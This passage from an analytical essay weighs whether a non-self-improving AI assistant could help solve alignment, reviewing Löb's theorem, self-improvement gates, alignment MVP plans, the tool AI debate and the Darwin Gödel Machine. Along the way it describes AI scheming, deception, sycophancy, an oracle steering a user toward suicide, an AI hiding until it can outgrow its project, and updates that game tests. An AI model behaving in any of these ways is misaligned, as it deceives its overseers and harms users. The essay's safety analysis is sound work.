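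### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a more technical difficulty in a 2013 paper on "tiling agents". These agents build successors that share their important properties, much as identical tiles repeat across a floor.

Suppose that an agent acts only when it has proved that the action leads to a good result, *G*. It does its proofs in a formal system *T*, a set of axioms and rules that can also describe *T*'s own proofs. Ordinary arithmetic is enough for this. The agent is considering whether to build a cleverer successor that uses the same system and follows the same rule. It would like to reason as follows, where □φ means "*T* proves φ":

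1. The successor will take an action *b* only if it has proved that *b* leads to *G*. So if it takes *b*, then □(*b* → *G*).
2. Whatever *T* proves is true, so □(*b* → *G*) → (*b* → *G*).
3. Therefore any action the successor takes will lead to *G*.

The agent cannot generally prove step 2, although it looks harmless. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* also proves φ. The agent can therefore prove step 2 for a particular action only if *T* already proves that this action leads to *G*. It would have to check all its successor's actions in advance, which would leave little point in building a cleverer successor. If *T* could prove step 2 for every sentence, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1.

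The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence *S*, constructed to be equivalent within *T* to □*S* → φ ("if *T* proves *S*, then φ"). Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *S*, because checking a proof is mechanical, and so it can derive φ. *T* can therefore prove □*S* → □φ. Now assume that *T* also proves □φ → φ. Together these give □*S* → φ, which is equivalent to *S*, so *T* has proved *S*. It follows that *T* proves □*S*, and therefore φ.

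An agent can get around this obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor does. If the successor uses *T*, the agent can use *T* plus an axiom saying that everything *T* proves is true, and can then approve the successor. But that successor can only approve an agent with a still weaker system, and after enough generations the system can't be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless series of agents whose logic never falls below a chosen strength, so the obstacle is not absolute.

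*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegating is harder than acting. An agent that delegates has to vouch for every judgement the other agent might ever make, rather than accept a single judgement about one action. A machine about to rewrite its own code faces the same problem, and it cannot even prove that its present reasoning is sound.

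A fixed assistant never has to do this, because it does not approve a successor. People can check its proofs and experiments one at a time, and can accept one result without assuming that all the others are correct. They may also come to rely on the assistant because it has usually been right, which does not require a proof that its logic is sound.

If the finished AI that the assistant is helping to design is meant to rewrite itself, someone still has to explain why its goals will survive the rewriting. But the assistant can work on this problem, and nobody has to solve it before switching the assistant on.

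Löb's theorem matters less to the argument now than it did in 2013. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle posed by the theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. The language models of 2026 don't prove theorems before they act, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from modifying themselves.

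### A modern version of the problem

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit that is closer to current practice. Many AI agents now propose changes to their own code or instructions, and an automatic "gate", such as a set of tests or a second AI, accepts or rejects each one. The researchers asked whether a gate that always reaches a decision could accept every real improvement and nothing else.

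No gate, meaning a program that decides whether to accept a proposed replacement for the current program, can judge every proposal correctly. Suppose a program counts as good if it outputs 1, and the current program outputs 0. Someone proposes a new program that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Nor can any program always find an improvement when the list of proposals contains one.

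A gate can still be safe if it rejects anything doubtful, although it will then miss some real improvements. So the proof does not show that safe self-improvement is impossible, and it applies equally to an automatic check on a design that an assistant proposes.

Another result from Moser and his co-authors does favour the assistant. A gate that runs a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time, can be perfectly reliable about their scores on that limited test. But the researchers constructed a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. A system that changes a thousand times could pass every test while its true score falls a long way. A frozen model can't drift this way, although a company that picks each new model by the same test could have the same problem more slowly.

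### Scaffolding and theorem-generators

An assistant could also help build a better assistant. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares this to building a stone arch. A finished arch is stable but a half-built one falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones over a wooden frame and removed the frame at the end.

Steve Omohundro proposes starting with AI systems that are limited and provably safe. These systems would help model human values and forms of government, and they would produce safety proofs for more powerful, less limited successors. Those successors would do the same for the next generation. The systems would also have to detect dangerous AIs that other people build, which Omohundro admits might require pervasive surveillance.

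Löb's theorem need not block this plan if the proofs don't depend on the program's beliefs being true, as with a proof that a program will never use more than a certain amount of memory. People can also use an independent checker at each stage, so that no system has to prove that its own logic is sound. It is much harder to see how anyone would prove that an AI respects human values, because they would first have to define those values exactly. Karnofsky's worry about proofs that use the wrong definition applies here too.

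Some early participants in the Friendly AI discussion proposed a smaller first stage, in which a program that could not modify itself would copy only the part of human thinking that produces mathematical theories and use it to prove theorems about Friendliness. Proving a given theorem is about as safe as AI research gets, because the work takes place entirely inside a formal system and a computer can check the result. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is more open-ended, and a program that is good at it probably needs broader abilities than a narrow theorem prover has.

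### A minimal viable product for alignment

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave the idea its modern form in 2022. He proposed building a "minimal viable product" (MVP) for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The term comes from the software industry, where it means the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.

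Leike thought the field had more promising projects than people to work on them. An automated researcher would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment research. Its original ideas would not always need to be as good as the best human ones, because it could produce a great many and people could pick out the good ones, which Leike generally found easier than thinking of them. He thought the main drawback was that much alignment research resembles ordinary AI research, so the same system might speed up AI progress even more.

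In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for a more demanding target, an AI that safely does every intellectual part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence, one in which people do all the research and one in which they first build an alignment MVP and use it for the rest.

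He argues that if the first route can work, the second can too, because building an aligned expert-level researcher should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People who could build the superintelligence unaided could instead build the researcher first and then have its help with the rest. The second route could also work even if the first can't, since people might be able to build the researcher but not the superintelligence.

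This is a strong argument that the detour is possible, but by itself it does not show that it is quicker. Building the researcher takes time, and a company might then use it mostly to make AI more capable. Carlsmith expects the detour to save time anyway, because he thinks the researcher is much easier to build and its work can then run far faster than human research. He acknowledges that people dispute this.

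Carlsmith also makes a newer version of Karnofsky's claim about timing. He expects that any AI able to take control from people would also be able to do top-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. So there would probably be a period before people lose control when somebody has an AI that could do this research, though they might not be able to get it to do so honestly and safely.

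His plan is to first automate the checkable research, which includes mathematics and, above all, experiments, such as training a model to behave deceptively and testing whether a monitor detects it. Many automated researchers could then improve the methods for supervising AI systems, predicting how they will behave in new situations, and detecting whether they are "scheming", or secretly working against their makers to gain power. People would use these better methods to safely automate conceptual research, where the main way to check an argument is to think about it. The weakest point of the plan is whether people could judge that research well enough.

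People could hand the work over gradually, letting the AI's research run while they reviewed it and intervening when they found a problem. But Carlsmith thinks they may have to slow down work on more capable AI, because even an excellent automated researcher needs time and computers. He thinks the plan has "a real shot", but could plausibly fail because people cannot evaluate the research, because the AI is scheming, or because nobody puts enough resources into it.

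### What the laboratories plan to do

OpenAI tried the idea first. In 2022 it listed training AI systems to do alignment research as part of its strategy, reasoning that nobody knew of an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode, describes the plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, within four years.

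OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after it began, when Leike and Sutskever left. Leike went to Anthropic. We can't conclude much from the closure about whether the method could work, because the team never got as far as building the automated researcher, but it does show that a company can drop such a plan long before its deadline.

By September 2026 OpenAI had returned to a similar plan, this time as part of its main research programme. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Pachocki describes the company's priority as building this researcher, "iterating with it on the alignment problem", and keeping people involved in the self-improvement loop. He also doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise from training to new situations, at least without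 help from more powerful AI. Karnofsky made a similar point about Friendliness theory in 2011.

Anthropic is testing the approach but has been less definite about making it a plan. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether models that already help build their successors could help alignment research keep up. In August, it called its latest results "early positive signals" and said it would further study automating alignment training, on models like those it sells. Its full report on the August results cites Leike and Sutskever for the idea that AI companies may eventually let AI automate alignment research.

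As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap says AI might fully automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams, including AI research teams, as soon as early 2027. Yet its public goals do not include automating alignment research. Anthropic retired the roadmap's alignment goal that day while it considered which goals would be most useful.

Both companies use their models to help build the next ones, so neither is relying on an assistant in the strict sense. OpenAI wants the same automated researcher to improve AI and to make it safe. It says it will slow down or stop if continuing would be unacceptably risky, and it concedes that it has not yet found a safe way to reach full recursive self-improvement by an AI that stays aligned.

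## The case that a safe assistant would be too little help

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that building a tool safely would take nearly the same team, with nearly the same skills, as building a Friendly AI, though he did not say that a tool was the wrong thing to build. He doubted that anyone could build one without most of the early theory that Karnofsky hoped it would make unnecessary.

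### Four parts that nobody had explained

Karnofsky's program works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of each action on a list, and reports the best one. Yudkowsky counted four "magical" parts in it, by which he meant only that nobody had said how they would work:

- understanding what the user wants;
- modelling the world well enough to predict what an action would do;
- finding a good plan without trying every possible plan;
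- explaining the plan to the user.

In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the idea of a tool more precise using AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. Karnofsky suggested taking a workable approximation of AIXI, having it print its plan instead of acting, and adjusting its goal until the plan looked safe. People could then learn from experiments without first needing a finished theory.

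Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could not even represent the goals people would want to give it. The programs inside it only have to predict the next observation, and nobody knows whether they do so by modelling atoms, quantum fields or something stranger. Its makers can therefore only give it goals about what it observes, not about the outside world. If they wanted it to make patients healthy, the closest they could get would be telling it to make the patients' readings look healthy. He said nobody could solve even a toy version of this problem, in which an AI with unlimited computing power has to make a certain moving pattern in a very simple simulated world. The programmers aren't allowed to tell the AI in advance what that world is made of.

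His example for the third part, the search for a plan, was the Rubik's cube. A computer can count the moves in any solution it is shown, but there is no perfect way to measure how far one position is from another, so it cannot reliably pick moves that bring it closer to the solved position. According to Yudkowsky, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Researchers worked out the cube's mathematical structure, invented an algorithm, and ran it on a cluster of computers.

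Karnofsky imagined copying the way people make predictions and running it on better hardware. Yudkowsky argued that this would not beat the 20-move solution, because human intuition doesn't produce such solutions at any speed. An oracle that did better than humanity would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

The example makes a convincing case that such an oracle would have to be very capable, but it does not show that the oracle would have to improve itself. Yudkowsky granted that people had solved the cube "without being self-modifying". A tool also does not have to beat all of humanity to be useful.

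Events since then suggest that a program can do this kind of work without improving itself. Language models whose weights stay fixed as they work now write much of their makers' code, and in 2026 such models helped to prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. It is less clear whether people could have built models this good without help from earlier ones.

Training has also supplied rough versions of all four missing parts. A 2026 chatbot usually understands what its user wants, knows a lot about the world, makes plans and explains them. But nobody can say in detail how it does any of this, so the parts are still "magical" in Yudkowsky's sense.

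### The cheapest cure

Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, of how a program that only gives answers could still do harm. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that there is no way, that the user will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The user despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

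Changing the oracle's goal replaces one problem with another. If its goal is only a good outcome, regardless of whether the user understands the situation, it may tell the user something false that leads to that outcome. If its goal is the user's happiness, it may talk the user into taking drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain. He thought "just make suggestions" sounds safe only because it is in English, and that the danger appears when someone tries to write it as a program.

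Karnofsky's answer was to keep goals out of the explanation. His version of AIXI would print its plan and answer questions by a fixed procedure, so it would never choose its words for their effect on the reader. That deals with the cheap cure, at least when the procedure is as simple as drawing a route on a map. Yudkowsky doubted that it would work for a plan beyond human understanding. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of positions. To make that intelligible, something has to work out which explanation the user will understand, which means choosing words for their effect on the user.

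On this point, Yudkowsky's worry has held up better than Karnofsky's answer. Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, so the effect on readers strongly shapes how a chatbot explains things. The well-known result is sycophancy, where a model gives users the answers they want to hear. This is a real problem for a research assistant, though a much milder one than the cheap cure.

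Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software naturally takes the form of a tool. A computer moves data around in its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's. People notice the programs that ask for their input, but most programs don't, because asking is usually more trouble than the advice is worth. The AI companies' move from chatbots to agents suggests he was right about this.

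### What giving up self-improvement would save

Yudkowsky thought it "unlikely, but not impossible" that people could use their own understanding of thinking to build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself. Such an oracle would spare its makers the problems of self-modification, such as the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but he thought those problems were only one part of the work. He also approved a summary of his reply in which a reader added that a superintelligent tool would be harder to build in one respect, because its makers would have to make sure it did not improve itself.

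Arbital's entry on KANSI, the non-self-improving AI that people build from algorithms they understand, is more favorable to the idea. It describes a hypothetical AI that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology by running something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on.

According to the entry, several hard problems would then become much simpler. One is reflective stability, or whether an AI's goals survive when it rewrites itself, which hardly comes up if it doesn't. Another is ontology identification, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky had raised about AIXI: finding the things people care about inside the AI's own model of the world. This should be easier if people know how the AI represents things and the AI does not keep inventing new ways to do so. It would also be simpler to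 limit the AI's dangerous abilities. (An AI could still get around the restriction by building itself separate tools for thinking, as people did with calculators.)

The makers of a KANSI design give up whatever ability self-improvement would have added. Nobody knows how much that is, or how early in an AI's development it would start to matter, so nobody knows whether a KANSI design could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. Yudkowsky thought the approach made sense for a large organisation, perhaps with somewhat better algorithms than its rivals, if it could do without self-improvement and not fall behind a medium-sized competitor. For example, an organisation with ten times the competitor's computing power would stay ahead if self-improvement were worth a factor of three, but fall behind if it were worth a factor of a hundred. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),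 formerly the Singularity Institute, gave this uncertainty as one reason for not restricting its work to KANSI designs.

A language model with frozen weights comes close to being a KANSI system by Yudkowsky's test, because he counted a neural network in training as a known algorithm. But he expected that people working with known algorithms would have a reasonably clear view of how the AI represents the world, and could therefore monitor its thoughts. They can do this far less than he expected, because they understand the training procedure much better than the model it produces. Today's frozen models therefore provide only part of the safety that the KANSI restriction was supposed to bring.

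### "Not at all"

In the discussion below the KANSI entry, Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim. He thought it "extremely probable" that AI systems which create other AI algorithms would help "not at all" with alignment unless they were already fully Friendly. If so, an assistant could speed up research in general, by any amount, without speeding up the alignment research that people need.

He gave three reasons. The first was that aligning an AI is harder than making it powerful, much as steering a rocket is harder than fuelling it. The second was Eurisko, which managed some self-improvement, but Lenat had to handle every problem of control. The third was that natural selection made people intelligent without making them care about spreading their genes, which is what it had selected them for.

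None of these arguments shows that a safe assistant would be no help at all, since a harder job can still go faster with help. Paul Christiano replied similarly on the same page that such arguments might show that people have a comparative advantage in alignment work, but not that AI would contribute nothing. Eurisko and natural selection show that a process can produce ability without producing safety as a by-product. But neither could read a paper or run an experiment on alignment, so they are poor guides to an AI that can do both when asked.

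Joshua Clymer, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also disputes the comparison with evolution. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* he points out that most people still want children, usually their own, despite contraception. If the desire to reproduce has lasted to this extent in a world so unlike the one people evolved in, what an AI learns in training might also last in new conditions. This is somewhat reassuring, but birth rates in rich countries have fallen a long way, and people would want an AI's loyalty to hold up better than that.

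The evidence from 2026 is against the literal claim. In August, Anthropic reported that its AI agents had found training methods that reduced alignment failures such as deception and worked better than experienced researchers' ideas.

A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that he meant questions that can't be scored, such as whether a model that behaves well in every test will keep behaving well once it could get away with something worse. The failures above can be scored, so an agent can try something, see whether the score improves and try again, which is how AI gets good at ordinary AI research. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay adds that capability researchers can always recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not be able to. If so, capability research might be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment.

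Jan Leike, who proposed the minimal viable product for alignment, concedes part of this. In *Alignment is not solved* he describes tasks that are both hard and "fuzzy", meaning there is no clear way to mark the answers. Research on supervising AI concentrated on these tasks for much of 2025, but he reports little progress and isn't sure why. He agrees that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, but he doesn't think this necessarily stops people from automating it.

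AI can help with safety research, but it may help much more with making AI capable. The success of frozen models at code and mathematics does not count against this, and if anything is what we would expect, because a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. If AI does help more with capabilities, an assistant could speed up safety research and still leave it further behind capabilities research.

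### Yudkowsky and Soares on asking AI for the answer

In 2012, Yudkowsky's main doubt about Karnofsky's "philosopher AI" was whether anyone could build it. He called it a "Holy Grail" because its owner could ask it which AI to build. He did not think it was impossible, since human philosophers manage something similar, but he couldn't see how to write a program that would *knowably* answer deep questions correctly if its programmers did not have the answers. By contrast, Deep Blue's programmers did not know which moves it would choose, but they knew exactly what kind of work it did to choose them.

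Companies have since found that they can train a program to discuss philosophy even though they don't know what kind of work the program is doing. The argument now depends on the word "knowably". In recent years Yudkowsky has argued less that people can't build such an AI and more that they could not trust it.

He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish a weak and a strong version of the plan to have AI solve alignment. In the weak version, AI only helps with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. They agree that a fairly unintelligent AI could help with that, but they say that reading some of an AI's mind isn't a plan for aligning it, just as knowing what goes on inside atoms isn't a plan for building a reactor that doesn't melt down.

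In the strong version, AI does all the work. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that people should not build or trust such an AI until they have solved the alignment problem.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book in *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, thinks it dismisses both versions too quickly. He finds the reactor analogy misleading because it implies that the missing piece is a deep new theory. He compares the problem to raising an army that won't stage a coup. The reasons soldiers sometimes disobey are no great mystery, and many tests give moderately good evidence that they usually won't. The hard part is checking that their training will hold in a new situation, and for an AI, better interpretability would help with that. One reader objected that this assumes the answer, because anyone who knew how to make soldiers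 reliably obey in the right way would already have solved the general problem. I think that is too harsh, since armies do get by on imperfect evidence, though a country that can survive a failed coup might not survive a failed superintelligence.

The book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, adds that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one, or an honest one from a trap, and that noticing a bad proposal does not help anyone get a good one. If developers keep rejecting an AI's ideas, they may end up with one too complicated for them to find the flaw. In a story that Yudkowsky and Soares find all too plausible, a young AI openly tells its makers that it will betray them when it matures. The makers blame alarmist writing in its training data and train it to stop saying so, which comes close to training it to deceive them.

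This story depends on the company as much as on the AI. A team could keep a frozen copy of the candid model and go on studying it, but nothing forces a company in a hurry to do that. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* raises a related doubt about whether companies would spend their AI labour on alignment when the time came.

MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that it expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had written that today's alignment work is insufficient for superintelligence, though not irrelevant to it. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Will MacAskill asked how anyone could know that this work would still be insufficient after AI systems had added to it, perhaps with extra time that people had gained by keeping those systems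 under control. Another commenter asked in return why anyone should be confident that it would be enough.

Someone deciding whether to use an assistant for safety research only needs to think that it might help, while someone deciding whether to build a superintelligence needs good reason to think that the safety work is sufficient. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes Christiano making a related distinction. He agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but disagrees that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it.

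### How clever the assistant would have to be

The book's argument depends heavily on the claim that a human-level AI could not solve alignment. If that claim is false, people could use an assistant no smarter than themselves, which would be far less dangerous than one that outthinks every genius.

Yudkowsky's own earlier view makes the claim look less certain. In 2012 he wrote that if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem with human-level intelligence, and no penalty for guessing wrong, he would be "pretty relaxed about the outcome". An assistant that thought fifty times as fast as a person could do two hundred years of thinking in four. The extra speed would not remove the penalty for guessing wrong or shorten every experiment, but on this view the problem does not require more than human-level intelligence.

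McCluskey found a fuller argument in a MIRI paper. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* argues that an AI must be quite general and goal-directed to do the necessary tasks, and that such an AI could already cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned. He thought this was coherent, but he had a very different idea of which tasks were necessary. He would like AI systems that are superhuman at weighing large amounts of evidence but have little drive to bring anything about, and he would use them to predict the results of different approaches to alignment. He is about 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, and that the difficulty is telling which ideas those are.

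Clymer also thinks agents short of genius would be enough, as long as people could trust them with research tasks lasting about a year. These agents would build a slightly more capable and trustworthy successor, which would build the next, so no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

This plan's weakness is that errors can accumulate, as they do for an AI that rewrites itself. If each handover has a 98% chance of preserving the AI's alignment, and the failures are independent, a chain of 34 handovers has only about an even chance of preserving it. Clymer would reply that each generation also puts more work into checking the next, so the chance need not stay at 98%. That could well be true, but it depends on the first generation being trustworthy and on its successors getting better at checking as fast as they get harder to check.

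An assistant in the strict sense could not take this route, because it does not build its successor. This limitation matters little if human-level research is enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it is not enough, an assistant that does not improve itself would help for a while and then reach its limit, and people would have to build the next one without its help, at whatever speed they could manage.

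## The case that the distinction hardly matters

An assistant in the strict sense does not build its successor, but Paul Christiano doubts that this restriction is meaningful. In his comments on Arbital's KANSI entry, he treats "AI improving itself" and "AI helping people do AI research" as one process. Researchers already use powerful software to design AI, and he expects that software to improve until people have nothing useful to add. On this view, self-improvement has no definite starting point.

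### This year's systems and next year's

Christiano's main claim is that if people can align one year's AI systems, letting those systems help design the next year's does not make the new systems much harder to align. The new systems may well be harder to align because they are more capable, but that would be true whoever designed them.

An AI might also start designing successors that nobody asked for. Christiano replies that by then its makers have "already lost the game", because their AI is doing things they don't want. He allows one exception, which requires an extremely fast takeoff. A careful project might persuade every outside competitor to stop, but its own AI might then create a competitor inside the project. That competitor could outgrow the project, or hide until it can.

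This exception seems more important than Christiano suggests. AI systems often do things their makers don't want, and the makers usually fix the fault. A fault that leads an AI to redesign itself could be much harder to undo, even if takeoff is only moderately fast.

Christiano also tried to put Yudkowsky's worry into his own terms, though he was not sure he had understood it. On his reading, the danger is that AI systems might become extremely good at designing more capable AI but remain much worse at aligning it. People would then need an alignment method that keeps working on stronger and stronger systems without further help from their designers, and there may be no such method. A perfectly obedient program that searches for better network designs could cause this problem without changing its own code.

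People could refuse help from AI designers and progress more slowly, but this works only if their competitors do the same. Christiano therefore sees it as another plan that depends on everyone agreeing to use inefficient AI. He thinks such plans are "clearly doomed" unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is dire.

### Why AI might be worse at alignment

Yudkowsky claimed that AI systems that create other AI would help "not at all" with alignment. Christiano was not convinced, but he considered several possible reasons for the claim.

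One gap is that researchers can test a more capable AI by running it, but may have to ask a person whether alignment work is any good. That would be a problem if AI became so cheap and fast that human judgement was the main cost, or so advanced that people could no longer judge its work. Human approval is also a vaguer target than a test score, so it may be harder to train an AI to meet it. Christiano found these worries plausible, but thought there was a good chance of working around them. This is still the most serious of the gaps he considered, given how little progress Jan Leike reports on tasks with no clear way to mark the answers.

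Alignment may also be harder than making AI capable. In that case, Christiano says, AI speeds up the whole process without changing it much, so people with AI have about the same chance as people without it. This is true only if AI speeds up everything equally. Suppose that a safe design needs ten years of research and five years of watching systems in use, while a dangerous system needs sixteen years of research. The safe design arrives a year early. If AI then makes all research four times as fast but can't shorten the five years of watching, the safe design takes seven and a half years and the dangerous system takes four.

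The third possibility is that AI goes through many more rounds of design, and a failure in any round carries over into later ones. Christiano conceded that keeping up with the new designs would make alignment "materially harder", especially if each method depends on the details of one system. Keeping the same design for longer could therefore help. But he saw this as an ordinary case of giving up some performance for safety, not as a reason to treat self-improvement as a separate category.

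### Where people stop understanding the algorithm

Yudkowsky confirmed that he had this kind of uneven ability in mind. He still placed the dividing line where people stop understanding the algorithms, because human methods for monitoring the AI's thoughts might not work on algorithms that AI systems had invented. Somebody would then have to find a kind of transparency that still works after each redesign.

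This is a better basis for the distinction than the word "self", but an AI could make a design easier or harder for people to understand. Christiano had already noted that better tools might leave people with more understanding or with less. An AI could, for example, replace a tangled program with a short one and explain every line.

People can also lose track without any AI redesigning anything. Another commenter on the entry imagined an AI that starts with one set of features for describing its data and gradually replaces them with better ones it finds, while its learning algorithm stays the same. The commenter asked where such a system belongs but got no answer there. It would probably count as a known algorithm, since Yudkowsky accepted neural networks in training, but a monitor built to read the original features would no longer work.

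### Drexler's explosion without a self-improving agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a similar view by looking at how people develop AI. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI research as many loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. None of these jobs requires a program that can do everything. As AI takes over more of them, the results of each speed up the others. If AI eventually does them all, the result could be an intelligence explosion without any program rewriting itself.

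Drexler argues that the most direct way to improve AI is to use AI in ordinary development work. An AI that could improve itself would have to be good at developing AI, and its makers could apply that skill to their own development work first. Putting the whole process inside one agent would be harder and would gain them nothing. A company that wants to improve a product with a million users can collect data from every copy, train a new version in one place, test it and release it. Each copy stays fixed until the new version replaces it. People may call this "self-modification" if the replacement is automatic, but that depends on where they draw the boundary of the system.

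AI companies work roughly this way, training new models centrally and releasing them with fixed weights. But Drexler expected specialised components to do most of the development, and companies now rely heavily on general-purpose agents. Anthropic uses the same family of models to write its own code and to answer its customers. This weakens one of his safety arguments, that a component optimised for a single task would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

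If Drexler is right about the route to an intelligence explosion, a team that forbids its AI assistant to modify itself loses very little speed. But the ban also does very little to prevent an explosion, which could happen through a series of programs that never modify their own code.

### UberTool and the computer mouse

People have been using tools to make better tools for a very long time, so why has this not already caused an explosion? Robin Hanson raised this question in 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) contains his posts and Yudkowsky's replies.

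Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It sells a few minor patents, keeps the important improvements to itself, and plans to continue improving its tools in private until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

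Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart's team built many of them, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should do any better.

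Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough. A word processor makes it easier to cut and paste, but the hard part of writing happens in the brain, which the computer can't change. If Engelbart expected a 20% gain but overestimated tenfold how much of the work came from using a typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Engelbart's team also depended on the rest of the world for most of its progress, including its chips. If a company creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making its own researchers 50% more productive speeds up its progress by 0.5%.

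Hanson doubted that computers had helped so little. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in the 1950s, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of the gain that leads to further gains matters for an explosion. He thought it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the outside world's intellectual work.

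Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure is convincing, although he made up the percentages. But it implies that recursion is a matter of degree. The loop gets stronger as the machine does more of the work, whether the machine edits itself or people use it to build the next one. A 2026 language model does some of the work that Engelbart's computers left to the human brain. Researchers have to estimate how strong the loop has become, because they can't infer it from whether a system is called "self-improving".

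### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a real borderline case, a program that changes its own code, tries the new version on programming problems, and records the results. It builds on the Gödel machine, proposed earlier by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so the 2025 program uses tests instead.

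The starting agent was deliberately simple. It consisted of some Python code around a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round went like this:

1. The system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's log from a failed task and proposed one general improvement.
3. The parent made that change to a copy of its own code.
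4. The system tested the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if it did well. If the agent could still edit code, it joined the archive.

The choice of parent was random, but favoured agents with high scores and few working children. An agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and has *n* such children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as an agent with no children that solves a fifth of its tasks. This gives mediocre agents a chance to have better descendants.

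After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software. The starting agent solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to replace a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

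Nearly two-thirds of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench did not require recursion. In a control run, the original agent made every change, so it never benefited from the improvements, but the best result was still 39.0%. Removing the archive reduced the score more, to 23.0%. Recursion did have some effect, though. About 51% of the agents in the full run could still edit code, compared with about 33% in the control run. The full run also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the control.

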